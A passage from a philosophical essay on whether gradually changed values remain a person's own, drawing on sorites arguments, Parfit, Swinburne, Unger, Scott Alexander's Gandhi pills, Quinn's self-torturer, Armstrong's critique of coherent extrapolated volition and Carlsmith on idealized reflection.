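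The ancient Greeks had an argument of this form about sand. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, so a single grain must also be a heap. Philosophers call such arguments sorites arguments, after the Greek word for heap. Pummer (2022) writes in *Sorites on what matters* that ethics in Parfit's tradition is "riddled with sorites-like arguments".

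The heap argument also runs in reverse. One grain isn't a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap, so ten thousand grains aren't a heap either. Now suppose the convictions Agnes ends up with match, item for item, those of the landlord she couldn't stand when she was twenty. The landlord's values aren't hers, and one tiny change never turns values that aren't hers into values that are. So if we reverse her hundred changes one at a time, the values she held at twenty weren't hers either, which is absurd.

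Both arguments pass through the same sets of values, and the small steps support both equally. The conclusion depends on which end of the series one treats as settled. In the Combined Spectrum both ends are settled, because Parfit obviously survives if nobody touches him and obviously doesn't if scientists replace him with Garbo. Only the first end is settled in Agnes's life. Someone who thinks Agnes has made the landlord's values her own can accept the forward argument's conclusion and reject the premise that starts the backward one.

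A defender of the forward argument might also appeal to approval, which has a direction. Agnes approved of each change towards the landlord's values, and nobody approved of any change back. If her approval is what makes a new set of values hers, the argument can't simply go into reverse. But then it no longer matters that the steps are small, since one huge change that she approved of would do just as well. And if it is the smallness that matters, approval adds nothing and the backward argument is as good as the forward one. (Whether someone who approves every step has thereby approved the destination is a separate problem, which the philosophers' story of a pill offered to Gandhi brings out.)

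The word "hers" is also ambiguous. If it means only that the values are present in her, the conclusion can be proved without a hundred steps. If it means "the ones she began with", the second premise is slightly false at every step, because each change removes one of them. If it means "truly her own", the premise might be true, but the smallness of each change alone is no reason to believe it.

### Looking for the line

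If the last set of values isn't Agnes's own, the second premise must fail somewhere. The main replies to the spectrum arguments differ on what happens in between.

| Reply | 10 values replaced | 50 replaced | 90 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a sharp line that nobody can find | Probably hers | Either hers or not, and nobody can know which | Probably not hers |
| The middle has no answer | Hers | Neither true nor false that they are hers | Not hers |
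| Ownership comes in degrees | Nine-tenths hers | Half hers | One-tenth hers |
| The question is empty once we know the facts | "Hers" is the natural description | "Hers" and "not hers" describe the same facts | "Not hers" is the natural description |
| Identity is a further fact about souls | The same woman, if her soul stays | The same woman, if her soul stays | The same woman, if her soul stays |

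Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, believe that vague words have exact boundaries we can't find. Williamson holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, but that we use the word in ways too complicated for anyone to work out the number. If Agnes thought there was a boundary of this kind between values that were hers and values that weren't, equally likely to fall at any of the hundred steps, she could treat each step as a 1 per cent risk of crossing it. The chance that she had already crossed it would be 10 per cent by step 10 and 50 per cent by step 50. That would give her a reason to be careful, which the forward argument doesn't.

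The University of Notre Dame slides object to a sharp cut-off on the Combined Spectrum because it would make two almost identical operations differ enormously in how much I should care about them, and it could never be rational to care so much about so small a difference. The objection also applies to values. If Agnes at twenty has a reason to defer to the woman at step 50 because that woman's values are still Agnes's own, it would be strange for that reason to vanish at step 51 because the woman has changed her mind about one more thing.

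A line looks less strange if one of the steps is big. Agnes may change her mind about new clothes at one step and about whether strangers matter as much as cousins at another. It wouldn't be arbitrary if her values stopped being her own when she changed her mind about strangers, but that would show only that the step wasn't tiny. The puzzle returns if that change is divided more finely, so that she comes to think strangers matter 99 per cent as much as cousins, then 98, and so on.

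The question may seem to have no answer in the middle of the spectrum. The Notre Dame slides compare the case to a poor philosophy professor whose benefactor adds one cent a second to his bank account. After ten years he has about $3.1 million and is rich, but few of us would expect there to be an exact second when he became rich.

Williams thought this sort of reply useless to the person concerned. If you learn that one of five people will get hurt, you can hope it won't be you, because it either will or won't. If you fear some nameless horror, you at least know that it will happen to you. But if someone tells you that it is undecidable whether the person in pain tomorrow will be you, you can't work out what to feel. Imagining the pain from the inside assumes that it's yours, and refusing to imagine it assumes that it isn't. Williams found an "obstinate bafflement" here. Course notes from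 Pomona College describe a class that agreed with Williams that we can't imagine indeterminate cases of identity, but also with Parfit that there seem to be some.

The bafflement arises when we imagine future pain, though, not when we imagine changed values. Agony belongs wholly to the person who feels it, so the only question is who she is. But a set of fifty old convictions and fifty new ones is a mixture. Agnes at twenty can hope that the woman at step 50 succeeds in some of her plans and fails in others, without deciding whether the woman's whole set of convictions still counts as Agnes's. So the reply that the middle cases have no answer is much easier to accept for values than for survival.

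Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who believes that each of us has a soul, objects in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?* that a range of unclear cases needs boundaries too. Suppose a theorist says that it is neither true nor false that someone is you if she has between 45 and 55 per cent of your brain. We can ask why the range isn't 40 to 60, and any answer looks as arbitrary as a single line would. Ownership of values has the same problem, since nobody can say why the doubtful stretch of Agnes's life should begin at step 30 instead of step 35. This is a real difficulty, but it applies equally to heaps and wealth, and we don't conclude from it that nobody is rich.

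Swinburne also thinks there must be a truth about survival even when we can't find it. He imagines a mad surgeon who will put one half of Alexandra's brain into Alex's head and the other half into Sandra's, and will then kill one of the two resulting people. Alexandra, who wants to live, can choose which one. If there is no truth about whether she will be either of them, her choice makes no difference to whether she survives, and Swinburne finds that incredible. Agnes faces no such choice, because nobody's life depends on whether her convictions at forty-five count as her own.

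### Half hers

Treating truth as a matter of degree explains why the forward argument is so tempting. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a logic in which statements can be partly true. In this logic, an "if… then…" statement falls short of complete truth only by as much as its second half is less true than its first. Suppose that "these values are hers" is completely true of Agnes's first set and becomes one percentage point less true at each step. Then each claim that "if this set is hers, so is the next" is 99 per cent true, so each step looks right. But the argument needs a hundred of these claims, and their small shortfalls add up to a completely false conclusion.

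Swinburne argues that personal identity can't come in degrees. Suppose each half of Alexandra's brain goes into a different head, producing Alex and Sandra, and then Alex wins a million dollars while kidnappers torture Sandra. If Alexandra were partly identical to both, she should expect an experience that was partly pleasant and partly horrible, or one that only part of her enjoyed. But Alex is just delighted and Sandra is just in agony. This is a good objection to partial identity, but it doesn't apply to values, since two people can share some of their convictions. Gustafsson notes in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that in the middle of Parfit's spectrum we also seem to have what matters in survival only to a limited degree. He adds that a fixed threshold of connectedness might make sense in a theory of identity, but makes less sense in a theory of what matters.

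The degrees in the table, however, measure how closely Agnes's later values resemble her earlier ones. A conviction she reached at fifty after years of thought may be as fully her own as anything she believed at twenty, yet it adds nothing to the overlap. Overlap can therefore fall to one-tenth while all her values remain her own. A conviction she has held since childhood does add to the overlap, even if she kept it only because her parents drilled it into her. If ownership also comes in degrees, they must depend on something else, such as how she came by her values.

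Parfit replied that the question is empty, because once we know exactly which memories and traits a person in the middle of the spectrum will have, there is nothing more to learn about whether he will be Parfit. He had already made a similar point in *Later selves and moral principles*, using family ties. All your relatives are equally your relatives, but a parent is a much closer relative than a remote cousin. Similarly, we can say that someone either is or isn't the same person, although the underlying facts are matters of degree. He suggested that our moral judgements might also vary by degree. For example, a convict who now has only weak psychological connections to the man who committed the crime might deserve less punishment, much as an accomplice deserves less for playing a smaller part.

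We could draw a line anyway, just as we could decide to call any ten grains a heap, but Parfit thought that an arbitrary line couldn't have any rational or moral importance. It would be irrational to regard the last case before the line as being as good as ordinary survival, and the next case as being as bad as death. This means Agnes can't decide whether to defer to the woman at step 50 by first settling whether to call that woman's values "mine". She would have to look at the values themselves, and at what she thinks of the fifty that have changed.

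Parfit's reply works only if we know all the relevant facts, and we can't learn all of them by counting how many convictions changed. We also need to know, for example, whether Agnes changed them by reflection or a surgeon changed them for her. So if we know only the count, it is not empty to ask whether her new values are her own. Even once we know how every change came about, there may be borderline cases, since honest persuasion shades into pressure. Whether the question is then empty depends on what makes values one's own.

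### A fact about souls

Swinburne rejects the view that survival consists in physical and psychological relations. As Schwenkler (2021) summarizes his argument in *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, there is always a fact about whether a person at one time is the same person as someone at another time, and theories built from such relations can't settle every case. Swinburne concludes that being the same person consists in having the same soul. He accepts that somewhere on Parfit's spectrum, replacing one more neuron would bring a different person into existence. Parfit finds this hard to believe, but Swinburne replies that it is at least comprehensible, and that small causes often have large effects. A butterfly can cause a hurricane on the other side of the world, and a tiny change in the chemicals between two neurons can make many others fire.

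But we can see a hurricane, and it isn't clear what we would see if a soul left. Parfit conceded that if souls carried our memories and character, scientists who replaced enough of a brain would see these suddenly vanish at some point. That would be evidence of a sharp line, but we have much evidence that psychological connections depend on the brain and can weaken gradually. The Notre Dame slides point out that if souls don't carry memories and character, a person who had an operation in the middle of the spectrum might be unable to tell afterwards whether she had survived.

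Even if Swinburne is right, his view doesn't settle whether Agnes's values at seventy are her own. Her soul could remain while she changes every conviction, or another soul with exactly the same convictions could replace it.

### Surviving the loss of every value

Peter Unger, who also thought that Parfit and others had gone wrong about survival, divided a person's mind into two parts in *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990). Her core psychology consists of basic capacities that she shares with nearly every other human being, such as being conscious, reasoning in simple ways and forming simple intentions. Her distinctive psychology is everything that sets her apart from other people, including her particular memories, character and values. Unger held that a person survives as long as her brain, or something physically continuous enough with it, keeps supporting her core psychology, even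 if she loses her distinctive psychology entirely. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value* (Unger, 1990), he calls the account "psychologically aimed" and "physically based".

On this view, Parfit would survive every operation in the Psychological Spectrum, because a single brain would support his core capacities throughout, even if they came to serve Napoleon's ambitions. He wouldn't survive the far end of the Combined Spectrum, where none of his brain is left. Agnes clearly survives, as she did on Snowdon's view, because she would have survived even losing all her values at once.

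In a later essay, *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) tested our beliefs about survival by asking what pain we would accept. Suppose a surgeon is about to replace your heart with a plastic pump, and the person who wakes up will suffer far greater pain unless you accept considerable pain now. Thinking only of yourself, you would accept it, which shows that you expect to be that person. Now suppose a surgeon swaps your brain with that of your exact twin. You would accept pain now to spare the person who gets your brain, but not to spare the person with your old body and your twin's brain.

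Your twin is exactly like you, so he holds all your values. If Unger is right about how you would choose, sharing all your values gives you no self-interested reason to spare him pain. But Agnes at twenty has such a reason to spare the woman of seventy, who holds none of her values. So a person can survive losing all her values, and someone else can hold all of them.

Unger also applied the test to animals. He imagined swapping the brain of a dog called Oscar with that of an exactly similar dog, and thought that anyone who cared about Oscar would want to spare the dog with Oscar's brain. He concluded that people and dogs survive in the same way, for exactly as long as their minds do. Dogs have minds and feel pain, but they don't have convictions of the kind Agnes had at twenty. If dogs and people survive under the same conditions, convictions can't be among them.

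This evidence has two limits. Unger presents the test as a guide to what we believe most deeply, and our deepest beliefs about survival might be mistaken. The test also uses pain, as Williams's does, which makes it a good way to find out who will be there but a poor way to find out how much she will have lost. We could instead ask Agnes, at twenty, to choose a trustee for a fund that will give money to strangers in fifty years. She can pick either herself at seventy or a young woman she has never met, who is certain to keep all hundred of Agnes's convictions for life. Agnes might reasonably choose the young woman, even though the woman of seventy will be Agnes herself.

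## Approval at every step, and whether it reaches the endpoint

At twenty, Agnes might put more trust in a stranger who will keep her convictions than in the old woman she will become. But she will approve every change along the way. This is stepwise approval, in which a person approves each small change as it comes but need not, at any stage, approve the whole series. The blogger Scott Alexander invented a case that plainly shows someone can agree to every step without agreeing to where the steps lead.

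### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would. Then he is offered a million dollars to take a pill that will make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. With 99 per cent of his reluctance left, he would be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. So Gandhi takes the pill, and then gets the same offer again.

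Suppose that the original Gandhi, after thinking it over, would take only five pills, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of still pursuing his pacifist ideals. But the Gandhi at 95 will decide about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but 90 seems all right to him. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a Gandhi five points more murderous than himself, but no worse. Then the Gandhi at 95 aims for 90, the Gandhi at 90 aims for 85, and so on until Gandhi is a murderer.

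The result depends on the starting point from which each Gandhi measures his five points. Suppose his reluctance starts at 100 and falls by one point with each pill.

- Measured from the present: a Gandhi at level *r* accepts any level down to *r* − 5. The next pill takes him to *r* − 1, which is higher than *r* − 5 whatever *r* is. So he always takes it, and after a hundred pills he is at 0.
- Measured from the start: every Gandhi accepts any level down to 100 − 5, which is 95. The fifth pill takes him to 95, so he takes it. The sixth would take him to 94, so he refuses it and keeps his five million dollars.

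If Gandhi measures each drop from the present, a stricter conscience protects him only if it rules out even the first pill. With a tolerance of one point, he would still take every pill and reach 0, while with a tolerance of half a point he would take none. If he measures from the start, a stricter conscience stops him sooner. With a tolerance of two points, he would stop at 98.

Of the hundred Gandhis who swallow a pill, only the last five approve of the endpoint. The other ninety-five, from the one at 100 down to the one at 6, would refuse a single pill that took them straight to 0. So "acceptable to", like Parfit's strong connectedness, is not transitive.

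### Fences, and choosing the whole slope

Gandhi could simply refuse the first pill. Alexander finds this odd, since Gandhi would be giving up a free million dollars to avoid becoming a man who behaves almost exactly as he does now. He suggests that Gandhi instead put a fence at a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), an arbitrary point that gains special importance as a dividing line. For example, Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep the oath, he could leave his most treasured possessions with a friend and tell the friend to destroy them if he broke it.

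Alexander uses the same remedy to avoid staying up too late playing a computer game. At midnight, ten more minutes always seems better than going to bed, and at ten past it seems better again. But if he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, he can treat the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing until dawn, which scares him enough to turn the computer off.

A fence has to bind a later self who would have put it somewhere else. Alexander notes that the Gandhi at 95 would gladly use the same method to protect his own limit of 90. The oath works because the pills weaken only Gandhi's reluctance to kill, not his respect for oaths. Agnes could have signed a pledge at twenty to give away half her wages for life, but she couldn't count on keeping it, because the conviction that people should keep youthful pledges might be one of the fifty she later drops.

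Another reply is that Gandhi doesn't need an oath if he treats the slope as a single choice. He can see that the Gandhi at 95 will reason much as he does, and so will the Gandhi at 90. Each pill will leave him willing to take the next, so in taking one he is choosing the rampage. People give an alcoholic the same advice when they tell him there is no such thing as just one drink.

This reply seems to tell Gandhi to refuse the first pill, but it assumes that the later Gandhis will be short-sighted. Suppose instead that each wants as much money as he can get, knows exactly what the later ones will do, and refuses a pill only if it would eventually leave him more than five points below his present level. Starting from the bottom, a Gandhi at 5 or below doesn't mind ending at 0, so he carries on. The Gandhi at 6 sees that one more pill will lead him to 0, six points down, so he refuses. Those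 from 7 to 11 can therefore carry on, knowing they will stop at 6. The Gandhi at 12 would also end up at 6, so he refuses. The same thing happens at every multiple of six, and the highest one below 100 is 96. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects four million dollars and stops, without needing an oath or a friend's help.

So the slide to 0 requires Gandhis who look only at the next step. But the good result is fragile. If each Gandhi tolerated a drop of four points instead of five, the stopping points would be the multiples of five, and since 100 is one of them, the Gandhi who starts there would refuse even the first pill. The result also requires every Gandhi to be certain what all the later ones will do. Agnes at twenty-six doesn't know what she will think at thirty-three, because she doesn't know that she will have a daughter.

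### Sliding without changing one's mind

Gandhi's pills change what he wants, but the man in the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) can end up just as far from where he started while wanting the same things throughout. He agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. Each week he can try out different settings, but he must then either return to his current one or permanently move up by one, for which he gets $10,000. Every week he has a good reason to move up. But at 1000 he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.

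His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000. Some defenders of standard rational choice theory deny that such preferences could all be reasonable. They can say that if the pain really adds up, some steps must do him more harm than the money makes up for, whether or not he feels the difference. Most writers on the puzzle accept the preferences and ask where he goes wrong.

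The usual advice is to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and stick to it, like Gandhi with his oath. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, thinks this doesn't identify the man's mistake. If he never makes a plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and then reaches 1000, he has clearly been irrational even though he had no plan to break. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the irrationality in the whole series of choices. His goal, a life without much pain, is vague, so there is no particular week in which he has to stop, but he fails if he never does. Similarly, someone who wants to write a good book doesn't have to type on any particular afternoon. White agrees that the pattern matters, but objects that their account gives the man too little guidance about what to do in any given week.

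White proposes that the man may move up a setting only if that step could have been part of a plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. He has to compare each setting with all the earlier ones. His mistake was to compare it only with the one just before it, a "shifting baseline". As an example of a reasonable plan, White borrows Erik Carlson's suggestion to stop at the highest setting the man prefers to every lower one. If the man can't tell which setting that is, he can compare settings fifty apart, where the differences are easier to feel.

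This is the tolerance measured from the start, adapted to a man whose preferences never change. It would stop Gandhi at 95, since he knows in advance exactly what the pills will do. White applies the rule only if the person knew enough at the start to make a plan and nothing relevant has since changed in a way she couldn't reasonably have foreseen. At twenty, Agnes couldn't have known that her generous friends would burn out, so the rule leaves her free to respond to that. It may still apply to changes she could easily have predicted.

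The two men also differ in what they think afterwards. The self-torturer at setting 1000 wishes he had never started, and he had plenty of warning because he could try the higher settings every week. Gandhi after a hundred pills has no reluctance to kill and presumably doesn't regret losing that reluctance. He could look ahead too, but the more pills he has taken, the less he will be disturbed by what he would become.

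Most arguments about slippery slopes concern groups. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), counts as a slippery slope any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. His example is a law requiring people to register their guns, which might lead to the government confiscating them. This could happen in several ways:

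- Registration might change people's attitudes, so that they come to see owning a gun as a privilege the government grants.
- People might ignore registration because it is a small change, and then ignore a series of other small changes that add up to something like confiscation.
- It might put some people off buying guns, so that fewer voters have a reason to oppose confiscation.
- It might make confiscation cheaper, because the government would know who had the guns.

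Only the first resembles Gandhi's pills. Agnes may be on several of these slopes at once. Owning one house probably makes her think better of landlords, but it would make a second house easier to buy even if her opinions stayed the same. Volokh mentions in a footnote that people may fear that supporting the first step will lead them to support the last one themselves. He sets this case aside, though it is the one Gandhi and Agnes are in. He cites another legal scholar, Frederick Schauer, who compares such people to smokers who keep no cigarettes in the house while trying to quit.

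Volokh doesn't think the risk of a slippery slope always rules out the first step. A police force could lead to a police state, and in some places it has, but we still have police forces. He recommends asking how good the first step is, how bad the last one would be, and how likely the first is to lead to the last. These are sensible questions for Gandhi too, but they are harder for someone whose values are changing, because how bad the last step seems will depend on when she asks.

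### Seven Armstrongs

Gandhi takes the pills for money. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a slide in which nobody pays anybody and every step is an attempt to become better. His post, *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), is an attack on Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Armstrong didn't see why he should trust even his own extrapolated values, because the process might go like this:

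1. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. The more altruistic Armstrong makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
3. He can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Sentience has no clear boundary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. The boundary of life isn't clear either, as viruses show, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
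6. Anything might be beautiful to the right beholder, so he values everything.
7. Animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claimed only that this could happen, but the possibility was enough for him to want his initial values to prevail wherever there was a large conflict. He gave the seventh Armstrong's values no extra weight for having grown out of his own, since torture could also make him adopt almost any values. One objection is that he would reach these values by a path he wanted to follow. He replied that now he knew where the path led, he would have to change it. Perhaps he shouldn't become more altruistic, or perhaps he shouldn't tamper with his own motives, but he wasn't sure which.

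The commenters disagreed about which step was the first mistake. One thought it was the very first, because "more altruism" is too vague an aim to preserve anyone's values. Another objected to the growing list of beings who count as "others". If Armstrong's concern was to prevent pain, it would extend to the higher animals but never to rocks. A third blamed only the last step, since there seemed to be reasons for all the others. Another commenter pointed out that a boundary can be unclear without all living things being equally sentient. This seems right, and it counts against steps four to six, which all rely on the heap argument. At each of these steps, Armstrong finds a vague boundary and concludes that there is no difference between its two sides. If the later Armstrongs were really thinking better than the earlier ones, as extrapolation requires, they should have noticed this mistake.

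That reply protects extrapolation from this slide, but it doesn't help anyone recognize the next one. One commenter imagined showing Armstrong's list to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what rule forbids it. The human isn't clever enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI agrees and asks which ways of making him cleverer are safe.

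Several commenters looked for a test that the first Armstrong could apply. One suggested simulating an argument between the first Armstrong and the seventh, and accepting the seventh's values only if the first ended up convinced. Others asked what would happen if the seventh used hypnosis, or if the two disagreed about what counts as a fair argument. Another idea was to keep only the values that emerge from every reasonable extrapolation. This would probably remove the love of rocks, but it might also remove the best insight of an unusually good thinker.

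The most serious objection was to Armstrong's remedy of letting his initial values prevail. One commenter compared it to an eighteenth-century white man refusing to give black people rights because the next step would be to give women rights. Another compared it to children who notice that adults care more about work than play and decide that growing up is a problem to solve. A third pointed out that if an AI never gave anyone values they now find objectionable, committed racists would stay racist. He suggested letting values move only two or three steps from the present before the person reviews the result. This limits how far anyone's values can move at once, but if the person who approves the result becomes the new starting point, their values can drift again.

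### Four things one might approve

People often confuse these arguments because "she approved it" can mean four things. She might have approved the next step when she took it. She might have approved the whole path at the start, foreseeing where it led. She might have approved a procedure, such as "reconsider a conviction when you meet a good argument against it", without knowing where it would lead. Or she might approve the result after reaching it.

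| Case | The next step | The whole path, foreseen at the start | The procedure | The result, looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred, who asks for box B once he learns the diamond is there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gandhi, stopping at 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the oath was his idea | Mostly, though he would like to go on to 90 |
| Gandhi, sliding to 0 | Yes | No | No, once he sees how it works | Presumably yes |
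| Quinn's self-torturer at 1000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| The seventh Armstrong | Yes | No | At first, until he sees the result | Yes |
| A voter who backs registration and gets confiscation | Yes | No | Probably, if it is majority voting | Only if her own attitudes have changed |
| Agnes at seventy | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |

In every case in the table, the person approves of each next step, from the man who gets his diamond to the man who wants to destroy all life. Approval at every step therefore can't by itself distinguish a good change from a disaster. Approval looking back does little better, since it fails to rule out either of the two slides in which the person's own values go badly wrong. It does rule out the self-torturer's slide, because his preferences stay the same.

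Requiring approval of the whole path is far more demanding. It separates Fred and the Gandhi at 95 from everyone else, but it groups Agnes with the murderer, which may be unfair to her.

The procedure looks like a good compromise. Agnes at twenty can't foresee her daughter, but she can decide what kinds of reasons should change her mind. If she sticks to that decision, it seems to give the later changes an authority that a series of separate approvals couldn't. This is roughly what people mean when they appeal to the values they would hold after proper reflection.

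### Which reflection?

Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that "improved" can be defined neutrally, has also written about whether idealized values can do this job. He had been drawn to the view that something is valuable for you if you would value it after some idealizing process, such as learning all the facts and thinking them through. His doubts begin with a contrast between people and an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. Anyone could make the robot cleverer and then check that the goal was still there. People instead have a tangle of partly conflicting desires, habits and principles, which the process is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. So we can't test the process by checking that it preserved a person's real values, because on this view her real values are whatever it produces.

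Carlsmith then asks what the idealized person would be like. To know all the facts, he would need a mind far larger than a human one, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, in which light bounces between countless tiny mirrors in immensely complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain why it is good, but says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. He gravely tells Carlsmith that choosing to create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake.

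By stipulation, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process, but he doesn't think this settles anything. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see yet, or he may be an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith. Carlsmith isn't sure there is a fact about which is true. He also asks whether we would let a dog's galaxy-brained descendant decide whether to put the dog down. Most of us wouldn't, and it isn't obvious why the human case is different.

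He has a second worry, which applies even to modest improvements. The order in which people have experiences may decide where they end up. Someone might meet a woman who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he would have ended up with a different philosophy. Even a process long enough for everyone to read every book might not even this out, because a book can change how its reader takes the later ones. If Agnes had become a mother before her friends burnt out, she might have seen their exhaustion as a reason to share the work more widely, rather than a reason to give less. Then there would be at least two possible Agneses who had reflected properly, and "what she would value on reflection" wouldn't pick out a single set of values.

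The third problem is that a process that changes someone's values can also make them approve of the change, so their approval may not count in its favour. Carlsmith writes that "Self-ratification is too cheap," because someone who had brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could easily make you regard the brainwashing as a moment of enlightenment. You would approve of it because you would want paperclips and it would have produced one more person who makes them. A gentler example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it will think of it as brainwashing, but if he reads it, he will think that it opened his eyes.

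If approval by the finished person is too easy, we could rely on the procedure that the unfinished person prefers. Carlsmith finds problems here too. She may be torn between procedures, just as she is torn between values, and it is unclear why her preferences about procedures should outrank her other preferences. If a method of reasoning implies that Agnes should give up something she cherishes, she could reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. If her present choice of procedure were beyond criticism, she could never discover that she had chosen badly, but checking that choice requires a procedure too. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself spending a thousand years on each step of his reasoning, then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

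Reflection may still be useful. Carlsmith allows that different processes might lead to the same values, or at least to values that overlap a good deal. Hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to spend the world's resources on eating as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake. He ends up treating idealized selves as advisers. He most trusts a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time to see the effects of his actions, but who is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts advisers less as they become more alien, and he has to decide for himself how far to defer to them.

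This is a sensible attitude for Agnes at twenty to take towards the woman of seventy. It doesn't stop the slide, though, because at every age Agnes has to decide for herself how far to defer. At fifty she can consider her younger self's views and still buy the second house.

### In defence of going one step at a time

Anyone who rejects stepwise approval has to say what should replace it. People can only reconsider a conviction by relying on others they still hold, so Agnes couldn't examine all fifty of hers at once. If she decides at twenty-six that exhausted givers help nobody, she relies on the forty-nine convictions she hasn't questioned. If that kind of approval never gave a new value any authority, her values at twenty would have none either, because she arrived at them in the same way.

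The last point is a problem for anyone who wants to measure from the start, because Agnes's life didn't start at twenty. At ten she probably thought that her own family mattered most and that strangers were mainly to be avoided. Protecting those convictions from change would have prevented her from becoming the generous young woman she was at twenty. If we protect the twenty-year-old's convictions instead, we need a reason to favour her, but "those are the good values" is a reason to favour the values, whoever holds them and however they arose.

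A fence is also very restrictive over a lifetime. In the version where Agnes has a hundred values and replaces one every six months, Gandhi's tolerance of five, measured from the start, would bring her to her limit at twenty-two and a half, and she could never change her mind about anything else. Gandhi loses little by stopping at 95, because he would gain only money by going further, but someone who stops changing their mind at twenty-two may lose a great deal.

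The twenty-year-old's veto may also not be well informed. If she sees only a picture of the woman of seventy, with her rent books and her low opinion of charity, she sees the conclusions without the reasons. Fred would also be puzzled by a film of himself asking for box B. One of Armstrong's commenters argued that the first Armstrong should have no vote on the last one's values until he had gone through all the arguments. But going through fifty years of arguments is likely to change her. By the time she understands the case for the old woman's values, she may have become the old woman. So she either knows too little to judge the process or has already been changed by it. People who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp, as in the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, are in this position from the beginning.

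This is a strong defence, and it shows that giving a person's original values a flat veto is too crude. But it defends reflection, and people can approve a step without reflecting on it. Gandhi agrees to take a pill for money, and the pill changes his values without giving him any reason to think that killing is less bad. The defence therefore doesn't cover him, or the person whose friends wear her down or flatter her until she agrees. Outright manipulation seems to disqualify a change whatever she thinks of it. The defence does cover Armstrong, who has a reason at every step, so the right response to his case is to examine the reasons, several of which are bad. If all of them had been good, and stayed good when put together, it would be much harder to say why the first Armstrong shouldn't listen to the last.

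It also matters whom the reasons are good for. Yudkowsky wanted a comprehensible reason before he would hand anything over to an incomprehensible volition, and Agnes at twenty could ask for something similar. She needn't agree with the later values, but someone should be able to give her a reason that bears on what she already cares about. Some of the changes are easy to justify to her. At twenty she wants to help strangers, and she can see that people who give until they collapse soon stop helping anyone. The change at thirty-three is harder because she has never had a child, but she has had parents and may understand it. At fifty, Agnes buys the second house so that her daughter will be secure, though she already has plenty of money and her daughter is seventeen. That reason is much weaker for anyone who hasn't already decided that family comes first, and the young Agnes, who gave away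 half her wages, hadn't.

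## What makes a changed value one's own

At twenty, Agnes would have rejected the reason she later had for buying the second house, but that doesn't mean she was acting on somebody else's values at fifty. Some philosophers decide whether a value is a person's own by asking how she came by it, and others by asking how she regards it now. The causes of Agnes's changes were too mixed (tired friends, a baby, money) to separate these questions well, so it helps to consider a case in which only the cause varies.

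Ned, who is also invented, joins the army at twenty, believing that a good man should be ready to kill for his country. At forty he thinks that killing in war is always wrong. He has resigned, and would go to prison rather than serve again. He is at peace with these convictions and defends them with a handful of arguments. He might have got there in any of three ways:

- He reads. A chaplain lends him Tolstoy when he is twenty-two, and for years he goes on reading and arguing with other soldiers. He gives up his belief in reprisals first, then in bombing cities, then in shooting conscripts, and finally in war.
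- He makes friends. He joins a choir that includes several Quakers, who never try to convert him. He eats at their houses and helps in their soup kitchen, and slowly comes to feel about killing as they do.
- He is injured. A shell splinter lodges in his brain when he is twenty-two, and the scar around it spreads a little each year. Every year the thought of killing disgusts him more. He puts this down to growing up, and picks up the arguments later. Doctors don't find the scar until he is forty.

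Real brain injuries are rarely this selective, but the story requires it so that Ned has the same values at forty in all three versions.

### The right kind of cause

Parfit required Relation R to have the right kind of cause, and he distinguished three readings of that phrase. On the narrow reading only the normal cause counts, on the wide reading any reliable cause does, and on the widest reading any cause does. He illustrated the narrow reading with a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. The climber's companion shouted something just before the fall and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people can't remember their last few experiences before a blow like that. His apparent memory comes from the companion's report, so it isn't a memory.

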